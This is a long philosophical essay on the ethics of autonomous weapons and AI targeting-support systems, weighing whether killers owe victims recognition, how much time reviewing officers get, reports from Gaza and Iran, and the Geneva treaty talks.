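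Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons make all three worse. Operators tend to defer to a machine they don't fully understand, and may have only seconds to question it. The software identifies a person by matching patterns in data, which is always an approximation. Renic and Schwarz describe these weapons as "both a continuation of and departure from the past", and deny that using them is morally equivalent to genocide.

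The history is better evidence that autonomous weapons would continue past practice than that they would depart from it. Humans did the killing in South Africa and Vietnam, and many stood close enough to see their victims' faces, but their presence guaranteed very little recognition. The history also shows how badly things go when an institution rewards people for killing by category, and an army with thousands of autonomous weapons might become such an institution. That would be a good reason for caution about the weapons but, like Heyns's worry about vermin, it doesn't give the gunner a complaint of his own.

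The comparison with doctors also fails in the battery case. A doctor who ignores her patient could have listened to him, but the crew followed the rules and could not see the gunner. If the crew still fell short of the standard, then so does nearly every artillery crew, and defenders are again committed to condemning artillery. If the crew met the standard, then it doesn't require anyone to see or choose the victim, and the officer may have met it too.

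### Killing someone after watching him

Modern weapons have also made some killing less anonymous. In a 2016 review for the London Review of Books, Nagel describes drones as a departure from the impersonal destruction typical of advanced warfare, because a pilot thousands of miles away may spend many hours watching the person he is going to kill. The book under review, by the journalist Scott Shane, is about Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born preacher who joined in al-Qaida's plots from Yemen and died in an American drone strike in 2011.

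A United Nations report had warned that such pilots might develop a "Playstation" mentality, but Nagel finds Shane credible when he says that the pilots report an acute and disturbing awareness of the humanity of the people they watch, including their targets. The killing was also personal for President Obama, who spent hours each week on the strikes and had the final say over whom to put on the list.

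Nagel suspects that many people find drone warfare repellent because it is so personal. He writes that when a president puts someone on a kill list, this creates an "illusory sense of a more direct responsibility" for that death than for deaths from bombs and artillery. The killing feels like an execution, but Nagel calls it "just retail warfare" and thinks the responsibility is equally great in both cases. He also doubts that people who kill in war must put their own lives at risk. He says this idea is emotionally plausible but comes from an image of the warrior that applies only selectively.

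This may seem surprising from the philosopher who wrote that hostile acts must be aimed at their victim as a subject, since Nagel doesn't suggest that the man on the list receives something that the victims of a bombardment are denied. But he is writing about responsibility, and someone can be responsible for a death without having considered the victim, as the sleeping colonel is. So Nagel isn't retracting his 1972 essay in the review. The review does count against the view that the officer is less responsible for the gunner's death because she picked out nobody in particular at dawn.

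The philosopher van der Linden (2016), in *Arguments against Drone Warfare*, thinks that watching someone for a long time can make it wrong to kill him. He thinks people find killing by drone more disturbing than killing by cruise missile, which is just as remote and one-sided, because of the surveillance. "We see them playing with their dogs or doing their laundry," an American colonel said of the people his crews watched. In August 2009 a drone strike killed Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, while he was on a rooftop receiving an intravenous drip. His wife and her parents died with him.

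Van der Linden appeals to Nagel's 1972 essay, which he reads as permitting attacks on the threat but not on the person. He argues that the crew that killed Mehsud saw a medical patient in the care of his family and killed him as one. He thinks the strike was wrong for this reason and because it also killed relatives. He says killing Mehsud while he was directing a meeting of his lieutenants would not have been inherently immoral, though he denies that the United States had any authority to fight in Pakistan.

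He supports this with cases from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. A sniper in the Second World War saw a German soldier taking a bath and didn't shoot. In Spain, George Orwell spared an enemy who was running and holding up his trousers. Walzer regards such restraint as kindness, since the soldiers were permitted to fire. Van der Linden replies that these soldiers saw a shared humanity only briefly, whereas a drone crew may see it for days.

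If he is right, that is awkward for the relational view, because seeing the victim as a person can make killing him harder to justify. Defenders could answer that recognition includes attending to reasons for holding fire, such as Mehsud's illness. But Mehsud would have been just as ill if nobody had watched him. A missile fired blindly through the roof would have killed the same sick man, and it would be odd if the crew could have improved its conduct by switching off the camera. In any case, van der Linden's objection doesn't apply to the gunner, because the gunner is shelling people while the officer watches him from her console.

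Seeing someone on camera doesn't guarantee recognizing them as a person. Matt Martin, one of the first American drone pilots to operate in combat zones, was about to fire at a truck in Fallujah in 2004 when a man walked towards it. "The man wasn't really a human being," he wrote later, but only an image on a computer screen. Then the screen froze, so he didn't fire. Martin also describes crying along with American soldiers as he watched them mourn a comrade, so he could respond to people on camera as people. Obama spent many hours on the strikes, but later said that the machinery of the drone programme "started becoming too easy". Renic and Schwarz, who quote him, think the programme dehumanized its targets more at the level of policy than among the crews.

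In Ukraine, pilots steer small explosive drones using a camera in the nose, and they often see the man they are attacking until the picture cuts out. Sometimes he can signal to them, which a soldier under shellfire cannot do with the gunners. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The crew dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to the Ukrainian lines. The crew were far away, but they were watching him and could change their minds about killing him.

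### Deciding about a kind of person

Perhaps recognition doesn't require seeing the victim. The crew in the battery case knows that somebody at that map reference is shelling its side, which makes him a proper target. Skerker and colleagues say that someone can feel the weight of killing without knowing the victim's biography, as long as she knows he is a human being with the same basic moral value as herself. An artillery crew can know that about people it never sees.

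This would save artillery and most missiles, but it would probably save the software case too. At dawn the officer knew what would make a man a target, and she could have thought about the value of such men's lives as seriously as any crew does. Heller defends autonomous weapons similarly, arguing that humans determine which kinds of people and objects the machine will attack, even though they can't know every target in advance. He cites as a precedent the CAPTOR, an American naval mine that launches a torpedo when it detects a submarine. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) also argues that a weapon can extend its user's will even with no human in or on the loop.

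*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on Heller's article, asks whether programming a weapon in advance is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. The two differ, because someone who decides in the moment can respond to what is happening. But if killing were legitimate only when decided in the moment, a barrage that staff officers planned the night before and crews fired by timetable would also be illegitimate. The commentary also asks whether the human agency and judgement that matter morally are present "in sufficient quantities" in both cases. This suggests that they are a matter of degree, which seems a more promising approach than requiring a decision in the moment.

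Some decisions about kinds of people are much better than others. In what the American government called signature strikes, drone crews in Pakistan attacked men because they fitted the profile of a militant. The people who chose these targets often did not know the men's identities. Van der Linden cites a count from October 2014 in which only 703 of 2,379 people killed by drones had been identified by name. The officer's description picks out a man because he is firing on her army, while a profile may rely on signs that militants and farmers share. If recognition means attending to what makes someone a proper target, she did better at dawn than some of the people who chose targets by watching a screen.

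So defenders who argue this way can still object to vague descriptions, large search areas and long time limits, but not to autonomous weapons as such. The software case might be acceptable.

### What autonomy might add

The remaining possibility is that autonomous weapons have some fault that artillery lacks. Jenkins and Purves came round to a view like this four years after calling Sparrow's distinction illusory, when they joined Skerker in defending a different distinction. The three note that users of ordinary long-range weapons may also be uncertain whom they will kill and have no personal relation with their victims. They rely instead on the difference behind their argument about ceded rights, which is that an autonomous weapon, unlike an ordinary missile, "targets combatants for harm on its own".

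This separates the two kinds of weapon, but it gives up the idea that a missing personal relation makes the difference. The objection now depends on the claim that the machine has taken over the targeting, and anyone who regards the drone as the officer's tool will deny that.

It also requires an account of when a machine targets on its own. Sparrow said in his Ethics & International Affairs interview that if the CAPTOR counts as choosing whom to kill, autonomous weapons have been around for a long time. He added that some cruise missiles could already determine, to a limited degree, which listed targets to strike. If choosing takes more than a narrow automatic procedure, such weapons don't qualify. But that brings back the odd result that an army could avoid the objection by using cruder weapons.

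Defenders of the relational view could argue that the software case differs from the artillery case because the officer could have arranged to watch the gunner, while the artillery crew had no way to see him. Her drone carried a camera, and in the officer case she watches him through it for several minutes. Similarly, a judge does nothing wrong if she decides without hearing a witness nobody can find, but she does if the witness is sitting in the corridor. On this version of the view, people who kill owe their victims as much consideration as the circumstances reasonably allow. Artillery crews often meet this standard because their circumstances allow very little.

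This reply fits ordinary judgements about the battery case and the software case better than the others do. However, the duty it describes is fairly weak. It lapses if the enemy jams the radio link, or if so many targets appear at once that no staff could look at them all. An army might try to escape it by buying drones that can't send pictures back, unless the duty also covers what armies choose to buy.

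The duty would also apply to some artillery. Small observation drones are now cheap, so a crew may be able to send one over the field before firing. If the crew have a drone and time to use it but don't bother, they give the gunner no more consideration than the officer gave him at dawn.

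## Is it enough that a human approves the machine's choice?

An artillery crew may use software to search the pictures from its observation drone. A targeting support system proposes or ranks targets for a human to approve, so it isn't an autonomous weapon. In the approval case, such a system finds the gunner in the drone's video, labels him as a man serving a gun and adds him to a list. An officer reads the entry and approves it, and the missile kills the gunner. She has decided about him in particular, unlike the officer who launched her drone at dawn.

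Pfaff's article in The Strategy Bridge accepts this as respectful. To the extent that people still make the decision to kill, or act on what a support system tells them, he thinks they maintain respect for those affected. "To the extent" is important here, because the corporal who picked the gunner's map reference for being near the top of the list also made a decision about the gunner, and software could have done the same thing.

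### What the officer needs

Asaro described something like the approval case in 2012, when he wrote that it might be easy to put a poorly trained person in front of a screen that streams a list of targets and have her press a button to authorize each attack. His conditions of time, training, information and accountability are meant to rule this out.

The officer needs time to consider whether the gunner is still firing, and training to know that a man beside a gun might be one of its crew, a prisoner or a farmer inspecting a wreck. She also needs more information than a label and a score. If her screen shows only "artillery crew, 94%", she can't see anything that might count against killing him, such as raised hands. If she is accountable for the decision, she has a reason to take care, and the man's mother has somebody to question.

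The officer must also be free to reject the machine's choice. Asaro doesn't include this among his conditions, although his proposed ban asks for "discretionary control". If her commander makes her explain every rejection but never an approval, she may have time, training and information but little freedom to act on them. A high approval rate wouldn't prove that she lacked this freedom. A magistrate might grant nearly every search warrant because the police are careful about which ones they request.

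Asaro makes allowances for people who decide under such pressure and blames those who design and use systems that make rushed decisions more likely. That is fair, but if somebody owed the gunner consideration, he still didn't get it.

Much of the judgement behind the label comes from people the officer never meets. Responsible Statecraft reports that the law professor Laurie Blank uses the phrase "temporal accountability collapse" for classification errors that arise while developers train a model, years before a strike. For example, a model trained on America's signature strikes could confuse militants with other men of military age, as happened in those strikes. Americans for Responsible Innovation says in an advocacy paper, *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), that nobody can reliably predict how machine-learning systems will behave in conditions unlike their training. So the officer may know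 that the label is usually right without knowing when to doubt it.

Some support systems could help her. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) separate systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets, and warn that a criticism of one may not apply to the other. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for example, combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors and, according to the company, lets users ask questions in plain English. The officer could ask a system like that what the gunner was doing an hour ago. A bare list of nominations gives her much less information.

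However, more personal information isn't always more relevant. The facial recognition company Clearview AI, which has offered its services to Ukraine, says it has collected 2 billion images of faces from Russian social media. Such software might give the officer the gunner's name and a photograph from his sister's wedding, but neither would show whether the gunner was still fighting.

### A list and a shift

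Suppose briefings and breaks leave the officer 420 minutes of an eight-hour shift, in which she must get through the whole list. She could give everyone on it equal time, or she could spend twelve minutes on each of twenty doubtful entries and divide the remaining three hours among the rest.

| People on the list | Time for each, if she divides it equally | Time for each ordinary entry, if twenty doubtful ones get twelve minutes |
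|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 minutes | 4 minutes 30 seconds |
| 120 | 3 minutes 30 seconds | 1 minute 48 seconds |
| 480 | 52 seconds | 23 seconds |

The gunner is alone in an empty field beside a gun that has been firing all morning, so his entry isn't doubtful, and on the longest list she has 23 seconds for it. That is enough time to check that the picture shows a man and a gun, but hardly enough to find out whether he has given up. She may already have done the same check 400 times that day.

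Spending longer on the doubtful entries is sensible, but somebody has to pick them out. If the officer uses the software's own confidence scores to do this, the software determines who gets human attention, and a man it has misidentified with a high score will get very little.

Longer lists also leave more mistakes uncorrected. Suppose one entry in twenty is wrong, the officer needs five minutes to recognize a wrong one, and she picks entries at random. She can check 84 entries properly and will find about four mistakes, whether the list has 120 names or 480. She will miss about two on the shorter list and about twenty on the longer one.

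This results from the army's choices, not from the software. With eight officers on the shift, the army could give all 480 people seven minutes each. If it buys a faster system without hiring more officers, it has chosen to give each person less attention. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states take several steps, including keeping the speed and scale of these systems within human cognitive capacities.

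No fixed number of minutes would be right for everybody. Two minutes might be enough to decide about the gunner, but it might take two days to decide about a man with a radio who could be directing fire or calling his brother.

### Gaza and Iran

Journalists reported in 2024 that Israeli forces in Gaza used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants, and another called the Gospel to propose buildings to attack. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, cite reports that some soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. At that rate, one person could review the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days.

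The Israeli military disputed the reports, which relied on unnamed intelligence officers. It denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives required analysts to examine targets independently. The accounts conflict over what Lavender did, but not necessarily over the 20 seconds, because a directive to examine targets independently need not require a long examination.

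Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, refers only to the systems' "potential contribution" to civilian casualties and destruction in Gaza. This caution seems right. The war damaged or destroyed over 80% of Gaza's buildings, but that figure doesn't show which strikes began with a machine's recommendation.

The United States has credited AI with increasing the number of targets in the 2026 war against Iran. According to Shoker and Dorsey, it says that support systems generated roughly 1,000 a day. The campaign involved more strikes in its first 100 hours than the war against Islamic State did in six months, and hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, or a third of the rate at which the systems reportedly generated them. Officers may have rejected many of the proposed targets, or the forces may have lacked the aircraft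 and missiles to strike them all. The figure of 1,000 may also describe only the busiest days.

We can't tell from these totals how carefully anyone reviewed the targets. Two dozen reviewers working the officer's hours could spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets in a day. One reviewer spending 20 seconds on each would finish in under six hours. Shoker and Dorsey argue that such a pace risks overwhelming people's ability to verify targets and take precautions in practice. Their worry is reasonable, but confirming it would require staffing figures or approval times. Similarly, the monitoring group Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days, but the total doesn't show that AI contributed to any particular death.

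The Pentagon reported that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97% during an Army exercise. Officers could use the time saved to think harder about who was nearby, or to validate about thirty times as many targets. Shoker and Dorsey fear that the emphasis on speed will lead officers to do the latter. They also note that the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025.

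### Do people simply trust the machine?

Critics often expect the approving officer to defer to the software, a tendency known as automation bias. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that human oversight exists on paper in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, but that automation bias, bad incentives, opaque systems and political resistance to accountability undermine it.

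Shereshevsky and two colleagues tested part of this in an experiment. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a support system, especially if the collateral damage would be high. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias.

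Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations, but it is better evidence than a repeated assumption. He wants further research into the conditions that make people rely on AI more or less. An obvious condition to test would be the seventh hour of a shift, when a person has already approved 400 entries.

The effect of detail gives qualified support to Asaro's demand for adequate information. More detail made people as willing to approve the machine's recommendation as a human's, but the experiment doesn't show that they considered the victim more seriously. Distrust of machines wouldn't show this either, because an officer who rejects the gunner's entry out of dislike for computers saves his life without considering him.

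Shereshevsky is more concerned about how many lawful targets these systems can find. He and Shany point out that armies have often left lawful targets alone, sometimes for moral reasons and sometimes because they couldn't attack them all. In his illustration, a human-led process finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 a day, over 180 times as many. An army could then cause far more destruction without breaking any rule.

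The gunner might once have survived the morning because nobody had got round to him. That would have been luck, not respect, so losing it doesn't deprive him of recognition. But an officer with a long list may ask only whether each man is a lawful target, and no longer whether her army needs to kill him. Shany and Shereshevsky consider allowing AI-supported strikes only against high-value targets. The proposal is mainly about harm to civilians, but it would also shorten the list, and an ordinary gunner probably wouldn't be on it.

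### Each target, each attack or the order that sets the task

The relational view could require a human to decide on each target, on each attack, or only on the order that sets the task. In practice, these options may be less distinct. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief, describes a spectrum along which people and machines share agency in varying proportions.

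Requiring a decision about each target makes most sense when there is a list of individuals. The artillery crew could say that it had no way to see the gunner, but the officer can't say this once her software has made a file on him. If people who kill owe their victims as much consideration as circumstances reasonably allow, then people who use a system that gathers information about individuals owe them more. Shoker and Dorsey similarly argue that technology can raise the legal standard an army must meet by making more precautions feasible.

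A rule about each attack would let an officer make one decision about a battery of eight men. But armies have some freedom over what they call one attack. A commander who approves 340 strikes as a single operation has made one decision, but she can't have considered 340 situations. The rule would need to limit an attack to what one person can take in, including where and when it happens and who is there. Any such limit would leave some borderline cases, but it would clearly exclude the 340 strikes.

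Others, in line with *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, think that an order setting the task is enough, and the approval case gives them a further argument. Suppose six officers and lawyers spend two hours at dawn on the order, settling whom it covers, where the drones may search and when the software must hold fire. If the drones carry out thirty strikes under it, those twelve hours of human thought average 24 minutes per strike, about sixty times what the gunner got on the longest list. The people who wrote the order are also easy to identify, and they could think without a queue of targets waiting.

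The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that users of these weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck", or when and where. A narrower order would reduce this ignorance but not remove it. All twelve hours were spent on men like the gunner rather than on the gunner himself, so nobody could respond to something unforeseen, such as his kneeling with a photograph of his daughter.

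An officer with 23 seconds might miss the photograph too. If a rule requires approval for each target but sets no minimum time, the gunner could therefore get less human consideration than he would under a careful order. Defenders of the relational view have good reason to prefer an unhurried decision about him to both the hurried approval and the careful order. If an army can't provide one, they have little reason to prefer the approval over the order, except that the officer would have a small chance of noticing something.

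Officers may have to work out much of this for themselves. The Cove, an Australian Army forum, tells a commander that he was lucky "the process you invented in the chair" was the right one, and that the next commander might not be as lucky. Australia adopted a defence AI policy in March 2026, but the military was still reviewing the doctrine that would turn it into an operational standard.

### When software plans the operation

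An officer might consider every target carefully while software made the larger decisions. Sparrow's essay *Robots and Respect Revisited* discusses such operations. It is probably part of a series that Ethics & International Affairs (2026) announced in June, in which contributors revisit their own articles, some of the journal's most cited, and consider what has changed.

Human approval of each target doesn't solve the problem of a machine deciding whether to fight a battle. Suppose a planning system determines that the army should take a ridge tonight and must silence the gun below it by dusk. An officer watches the gunner for ten minutes, confirms that he is still firing and approves the strike. She has met all of Asaro's conditions, but no human decided that the ridge was worth a battle, and without the battle she would not have attacked the gunner.

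This may not wrong him. The officer can truthfully say that she killed him because he was shelling her side, which is a reason about him, and he has no right to a sensible enemy strategy. But if his mother asks why the attack couldn't wait, the officer can only say that the plan required it. Somebody who had examined the plan could give a better answer. So answerability may require a human to decide on the operation as well as the target, even if recognition doesn't.

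### What governments agreed in Geneva

In November 2026, a UN conference reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms, failed to agree on a treaty mandate. The conference works by consensus among 128 states, so majority support for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons wasn't enough, as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it.

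Jurist reports that the states gave the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, but postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

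The agreement leaves open which decisions a human must make. The experts' existing draft contains the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the ICRC wants "meaningful human control". People could accept either phrase and still disagree about whether a human must decide on each target, each attack or only the initial order.

The instrument might not cover targeting support systems. The experts' draft and the UN guidance that Jurist cites both define autonomous weapons by the lack of human intervention. If approval counts as intervention, an army could keep its software outside such definitions by having one officer approve the day's target list, however long.

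## What if machines would kill fewer innocent people?

An army that rushes or drops human approval may say it is trying to save civilians. Suppose forty enemy soldiers, the gunner among them, hold a small town, and an army has to drive them out. Its planners expect ordinary troops to kill ten civilians, an autonomous weapon to kill six, and officers who choose targets with advice from the weapon's software to kill seven. In each case they expect all forty enemy soldiers to die and the army to suffer the same losses. Nobody would knowingly attack a civilian, so these deaths are side effects or honest mistakes. The officers do slightly worse than the weapon because they sometimes overrule good advice, or hesitate until a family has walked into the street.

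Insisting on a human decision leads to one more civilian death if the army can use the advised officers, and four more if it can't. That is one extra death for every forty soldiers whom somebody considers in the first case, and one for every ten in the second.

| If recognition is | With all three options | If the officers can't use the software |
|---|---|---|
| An absolute requirement | Advised officers (7 deaths) | Ordinary troops (10 deaths), or no attack |
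| A weighty reason | Depends on whether considering forty soldiers is worth one civilian life | Depends on whether it is worth four |
| Worth nothing in itself | Autonomous weapon (6 deaths) | Autonomous weapon (6 deaths) |

Someone who thinks recognition is an absolute requirement would reject the weapon even if it would kill no civilians and troops would kill a thousand. Absolutists often defend such answers by saying that nobody may do wrong to prevent someone else from doing worse. That defense doesn't work here, because the army choosing between the weapon and the troops is also the one that would kill the civilians. Absolutists could reply that the army attacks enemy soldiers on purpose and kills civilians only as a side effect. But a constraint would be strange if it protected soldiers from one way of being killed, when the army may kill them anyway, and more civilians died as a result.

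If recognition is a weighty reason, someone who defends it could accept one extra civilian death to avoid using autonomous weapons, but refuse to accept four. Nagel allowed that even absolutist limits might give way in extreme cases. *Robots as “Evil Means”?* argues in a note that anyone willing to use any sort of weapon once it brings a good result doesn't really believe that some weapons are evil in themselves. So if autonomous weapons are evil in themselves, there must be some number of civilians whom an army shouldn't save by using them. It is hard to see how anyone would work out that number.

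If recognition is worth nothing in itself, the army should use the weapon, since six is fewer than seven. It should rely on the advised officers instead if they get their figure down to five, which they could do by catching mistakes that the software misses.

The planners might also be wrong, because a weapon that performed well in one town may perform worse in another. A predicted difference of one death could easily be an error. In his Ethics & International Affairs interview, Sparrow advises caution about accepting weapons because of what they might do in the future. He says that consequentialism plus science fiction "quickly leads you to anywhere you want to go". His example is firebombing an enemy kindergarten to frighten the enemy into surrendering, which he thinks would be wrong even if it saved lives overall. That would be wrong, but the army in the town isn't killing children to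 save other people. It is using a weapon that kills fewer civilians, and the people it may wrong by doing so are soldiers it is allowed to kill.

### Respect for civilians and respect for soldiers

Jenkins and Purves argue that an army can both show respect and save lives. They suggest that using autonomous weapons is consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect if it would be permissible to send ordinary soldiers and the army could expect the weapons to kill fewer civilians. Skerker and colleagues connect this argument with Nagel's complaint that the Americans attacked Japan's military through the lives of its civilians. An army that killed no civilians could hardly be guilty of that.

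According to Skerker and colleagues, Sparrow replied that we can't judge whether the weapons express respect for the people they target by looking only at the non-combatants they spare. This is a fair point. A doctor who shortens her queue by refusing to explain anything is inconsiderate to the patient in front of her, even though she is being considerate to the people waiting.

But the civilians still have a claim not to be killed, whereas the soldiers have at most a claim that somebody should consider them before killing them. Jenkins and Purves could say that the civilians' claim is stronger, so they don't really need to show that the weapon respects the soldiers.

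Sparrow also argues that the ordinary soldier is the wrong standard for judging autonomous weapons. Arkin argues that robots could do better than soldiers because they wouldn't be frightened or angry and could take more risks to confirm a target. Sparrow replies that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that others kill three. We can reasonably expect soldiers to obey the rule of distinction perfectly, even though they seldom do. Sparrow concludes that only someone who cares solely about the number of civilian casualties could defend sending a machine that will predictably break the rule.

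That goes too far. A commander can demand perfection from her troops and still have to plan for their mistakes. The law also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, so as to minimize incidental harm to civilians, as Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, pointed out in a 2011 speech that Asaro quotes. Kellenberger said it might be argued that this rule would require a commander to consider using robots or remote-controlled weapons where they would do less harm for the same military advantage. Someone can accept this rule without being a consequentialist, because it governs how to attack a lawful target and doesn't permit attacks on anyone else.

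### Consent under threat

If the town has a thousand residents, each faces a 1% risk of death from ordinary troops, 0.7% from advised officers and 0.6% from the weapon. Many residents would presumably choose the weapon. Sparrow would call their consent coerced, as with the villagers in Pakistan.

Sparrow imagines civilians in Sudan who must face either autonomous weapons or heavily armed nineteen-year-olds, who may be poorly trained, racist or both. The civilians may have had no part in causing the war. Another state may have attacked their country without justification, or their own government may have given the other side a just cause even though they had voted and protested against that government. Sparrow says that the civilians' preference for facing the machines hardly justifies the army in using them. He thinks any force the argument has comes from the lower number of deaths, not from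 the civilians' consent.

He is right that such consent can't make the attack permissible. If a kidnapper lets his prisoner choose between the cellar and the attic, her choice doesn't entitle him to lock her in either. But if she chooses the attic and he puts her in the cellar, he treats her even worse. So the residents' preference gives the army a reason separate from the casualty figures. If they preferred to accept the higher risk because they couldn't bear the thought of machines hunting people in their streets, the army ought to take that seriously too.

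Whether the charge of coercion holds also depends on why the army is there. If the forty soldiers are occupying the town and its residents have asked the army to free them, the army isn't coercing the residents, just as a surgeon isn't coercing a patient by offering a choice of two risky operations.

In either case, the residents can accept a risk only for themselves. If the gunner has a claim to a human decision, they can't give it up for him.

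### Software as an adviser

If a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than people can, or find a less harmful way of attacking, Asaro thinks armies should use it to advise the people who decide. He also points out that some of the supposed advantages of robots don't require machines to decide anything. For example, soldiers who operate weapons remotely are out of danger, so they avoid much of the fear and stress that lead to mistakes.

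In the town, Asaro's proposal would save three of the four lives the weapon would save. He says an army could "just as easily" use the system as an adviser, but this ignores the fourth life. If the officers follow the software every time, six people will die, as they would with the weapon, but the officers' approval will mean very little. If they use their own judgement, they will sometimes be wrong when the software is right.

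Something like this happened in July 1988, when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had recorded the plane climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The software had better information than the crew acted on, although it wasn't choosing the target.

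Advice is also useless if it arrives too late or can't reach anyone. Sparrow notes that victory in modern combat, especially between aircraft, may depend on making decisions within seconds. Enemies can jam radio links and attack communication satellites, and submarines have to keep silent to avoid detection. *Conscientious Centaurs* mentions similar pressures in its account of a "relentless drive toward autonomy".

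A weapon could contact a human only when it was unsure. Sparrow objects that this would sacrifice much of its speed advantage and its ability to work without a communications link. He also argues that if we can't trust a machine to make ethical judgements, we can't trust it to detect when its judgements are unreliable. The second objection seems too strong, since a trainee nurse may be unable to diagnose a rash but still know to call a doctor.

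Speed and silence matter most underwater and in the air, where there are usually few civilians to save, so autonomous weapons there would mainly protect the military's own forces. Sparrow gives an exception in his interview: a radar signal that could come from either a fighter or an airliner. Civilians are then at risk, and there may be no time for advice.

A town has more civilians, but the army often has more time there too. If the enemy jams the link, the army may be able to wait, or control its drones through fibre-optic cables, as both sides do in Ukraine. If it can do neither, and delay would lead to more deaths, for instance because the soldiers have started killing the residents, then the army does have to choose between ten deaths and six, and Asaro's answer fails.

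Brand, who argues for a categorical ban, admits that it would be difficult to stick to his principles if the weapons could reduce casualties by even 10%. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he replies that military strategy, rather than rogue soldiers, causes most unlawful deaths, so armies could save lives by changing their strategy, for example by letting residents leave before an attack. This is good advice, but an army could follow it and use the weapon too. If an evacuation reduced the expected deaths to five with ordinary troops and three with the weapon, the army would still have to choose between using the weapon and accepting two more expected deaths.

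### Orwell and the running man

Recognition itself may save lives. In his essay *Looking Back on the Spanish War*, George Orwell describes going out one morning to snipe at Franco's soldiers near Huesca. A man jumped out of the enemy trench, probably carrying a message, and ran along the top of it half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot at "Fascists", but a man in that state was "visibly a fellow-creature", so he didn't feel like shooting him.

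Michael Walzer retells this story in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), along with similar ones from other soldiers, and asks why it is permissible to kill soldiers who aren't fighting at the time. He answers, roughly, that a soldier has allowed himself to become a dangerous man and has lost his immunity from attack, even while he is holding up his trousers. On Walzer's view, Orwell would not have wronged the man by shooting him.

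The story is weaker evidence of the power of recognition than it may seem. The trousers were only part of the reason Orwell didn't shoot. He admitted that he was also a poor shot and was thinking mainly about getting back to his own trench while the enemy was watching some aeroplanes.

Another of Walzer's examples comes from the poet Robert Graves, who saw a German soldier taking a bath during the First World War. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to a sergeant, who killed the bather. Graves seems to have seen the man much as Orwell saw the runner, but his reluctance didn't save the man's life.

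These stories are also about enemy soldiers, not the civilians in the planners' figures. The planners have already taken into account that troops may hold fire because they see a child at a window. That may be why they expect the troops to kill ten civilians instead of twelve, so subtracting those two lives again would count them twice.

### Seeing a person and wanting to hurt him

A common explanation of cruelty is that people hurt those whom they don't see as fully human. *The Dehumanization Debate* (Traldi 2021) gives the example of propaganda that compares minorities to animal pests, and introduces the philosopher Kate Manne as a critic of the theory. In her 2016 article *Humanism: A Critique*, Manne argues that seeing someone as human can also provoke hostility. Only a person can be a rival, a traitor or an insubordinate inferior, and people may feel entitled to punish someone because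 they recognize him as one of these. One of her examples is Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in Isla Vista, California, in 2014. He said he was punishing women for ignoring him and choosing other men, which he could hardly have resented without believing that they could choose.

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, ran five experiments on dehumanization, by which they meant failing to see that other people have minds and can plan, suffer, love and hate. They predicted that it would make people more willing to harm someone for some further purpose, but not more willing to harm someone they thought deserved it.

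In the first experiment, 187 people rated how much they approved of certain practices and rated the mental capacities of the victims. Those asked about sweatshops and animal experiments approved more if they saw less humanity in the victims (a correlation of −0.39). Approval of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers showed no such relationship (−0.01). The second experiment asked 101 people about drone strikes. People who saw less humanity in Iraqi civilians approved more of strikes that killed them (−0.34), but the relationship was not significant for Islamic State terrorists (0.11).

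In the third experiment, 363 people imagined breaking a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that he was a man, while others read that he was called John and was ambitious and imaginative, but also high-strung and insecure. On a seven-point scale, the humanizing description reduced willingness to hurt him for money from 4.64 to 3.90. It made almost no difference when the reason was his behaviour (4.04 without the description and 4.13 with it).

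Rai and colleagues then tested whether imagining harming someone changes how human he seems. In the fourth experiment, with 352 participants, people who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for $10 rated him as less human than did people who didn't imagine harming him. Those who imagined doing it as a punishment rated him slightly more human, but not significantly so. In the last experiment, 362 people read that the stranger was asleep, which usually makes people see someone as having less of a mind. Imagining punishing him raised his average rating from 2.98 to 3.60 on a five-point scale, while imagining hurting him for money had no significant effect.

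The participants were Americans paid 25 cents to answer questions online, and imagining a broken thumb is very different from attacking a town. In the third experiment, the direct test of whether the description mattered more for money than for punishment also missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.086). Still, the results cast doubt on the assumption that an officer will be gentler with an enemy because she sees him as a person. Seeing him that way may make no difference if she thinks he deserves to die.

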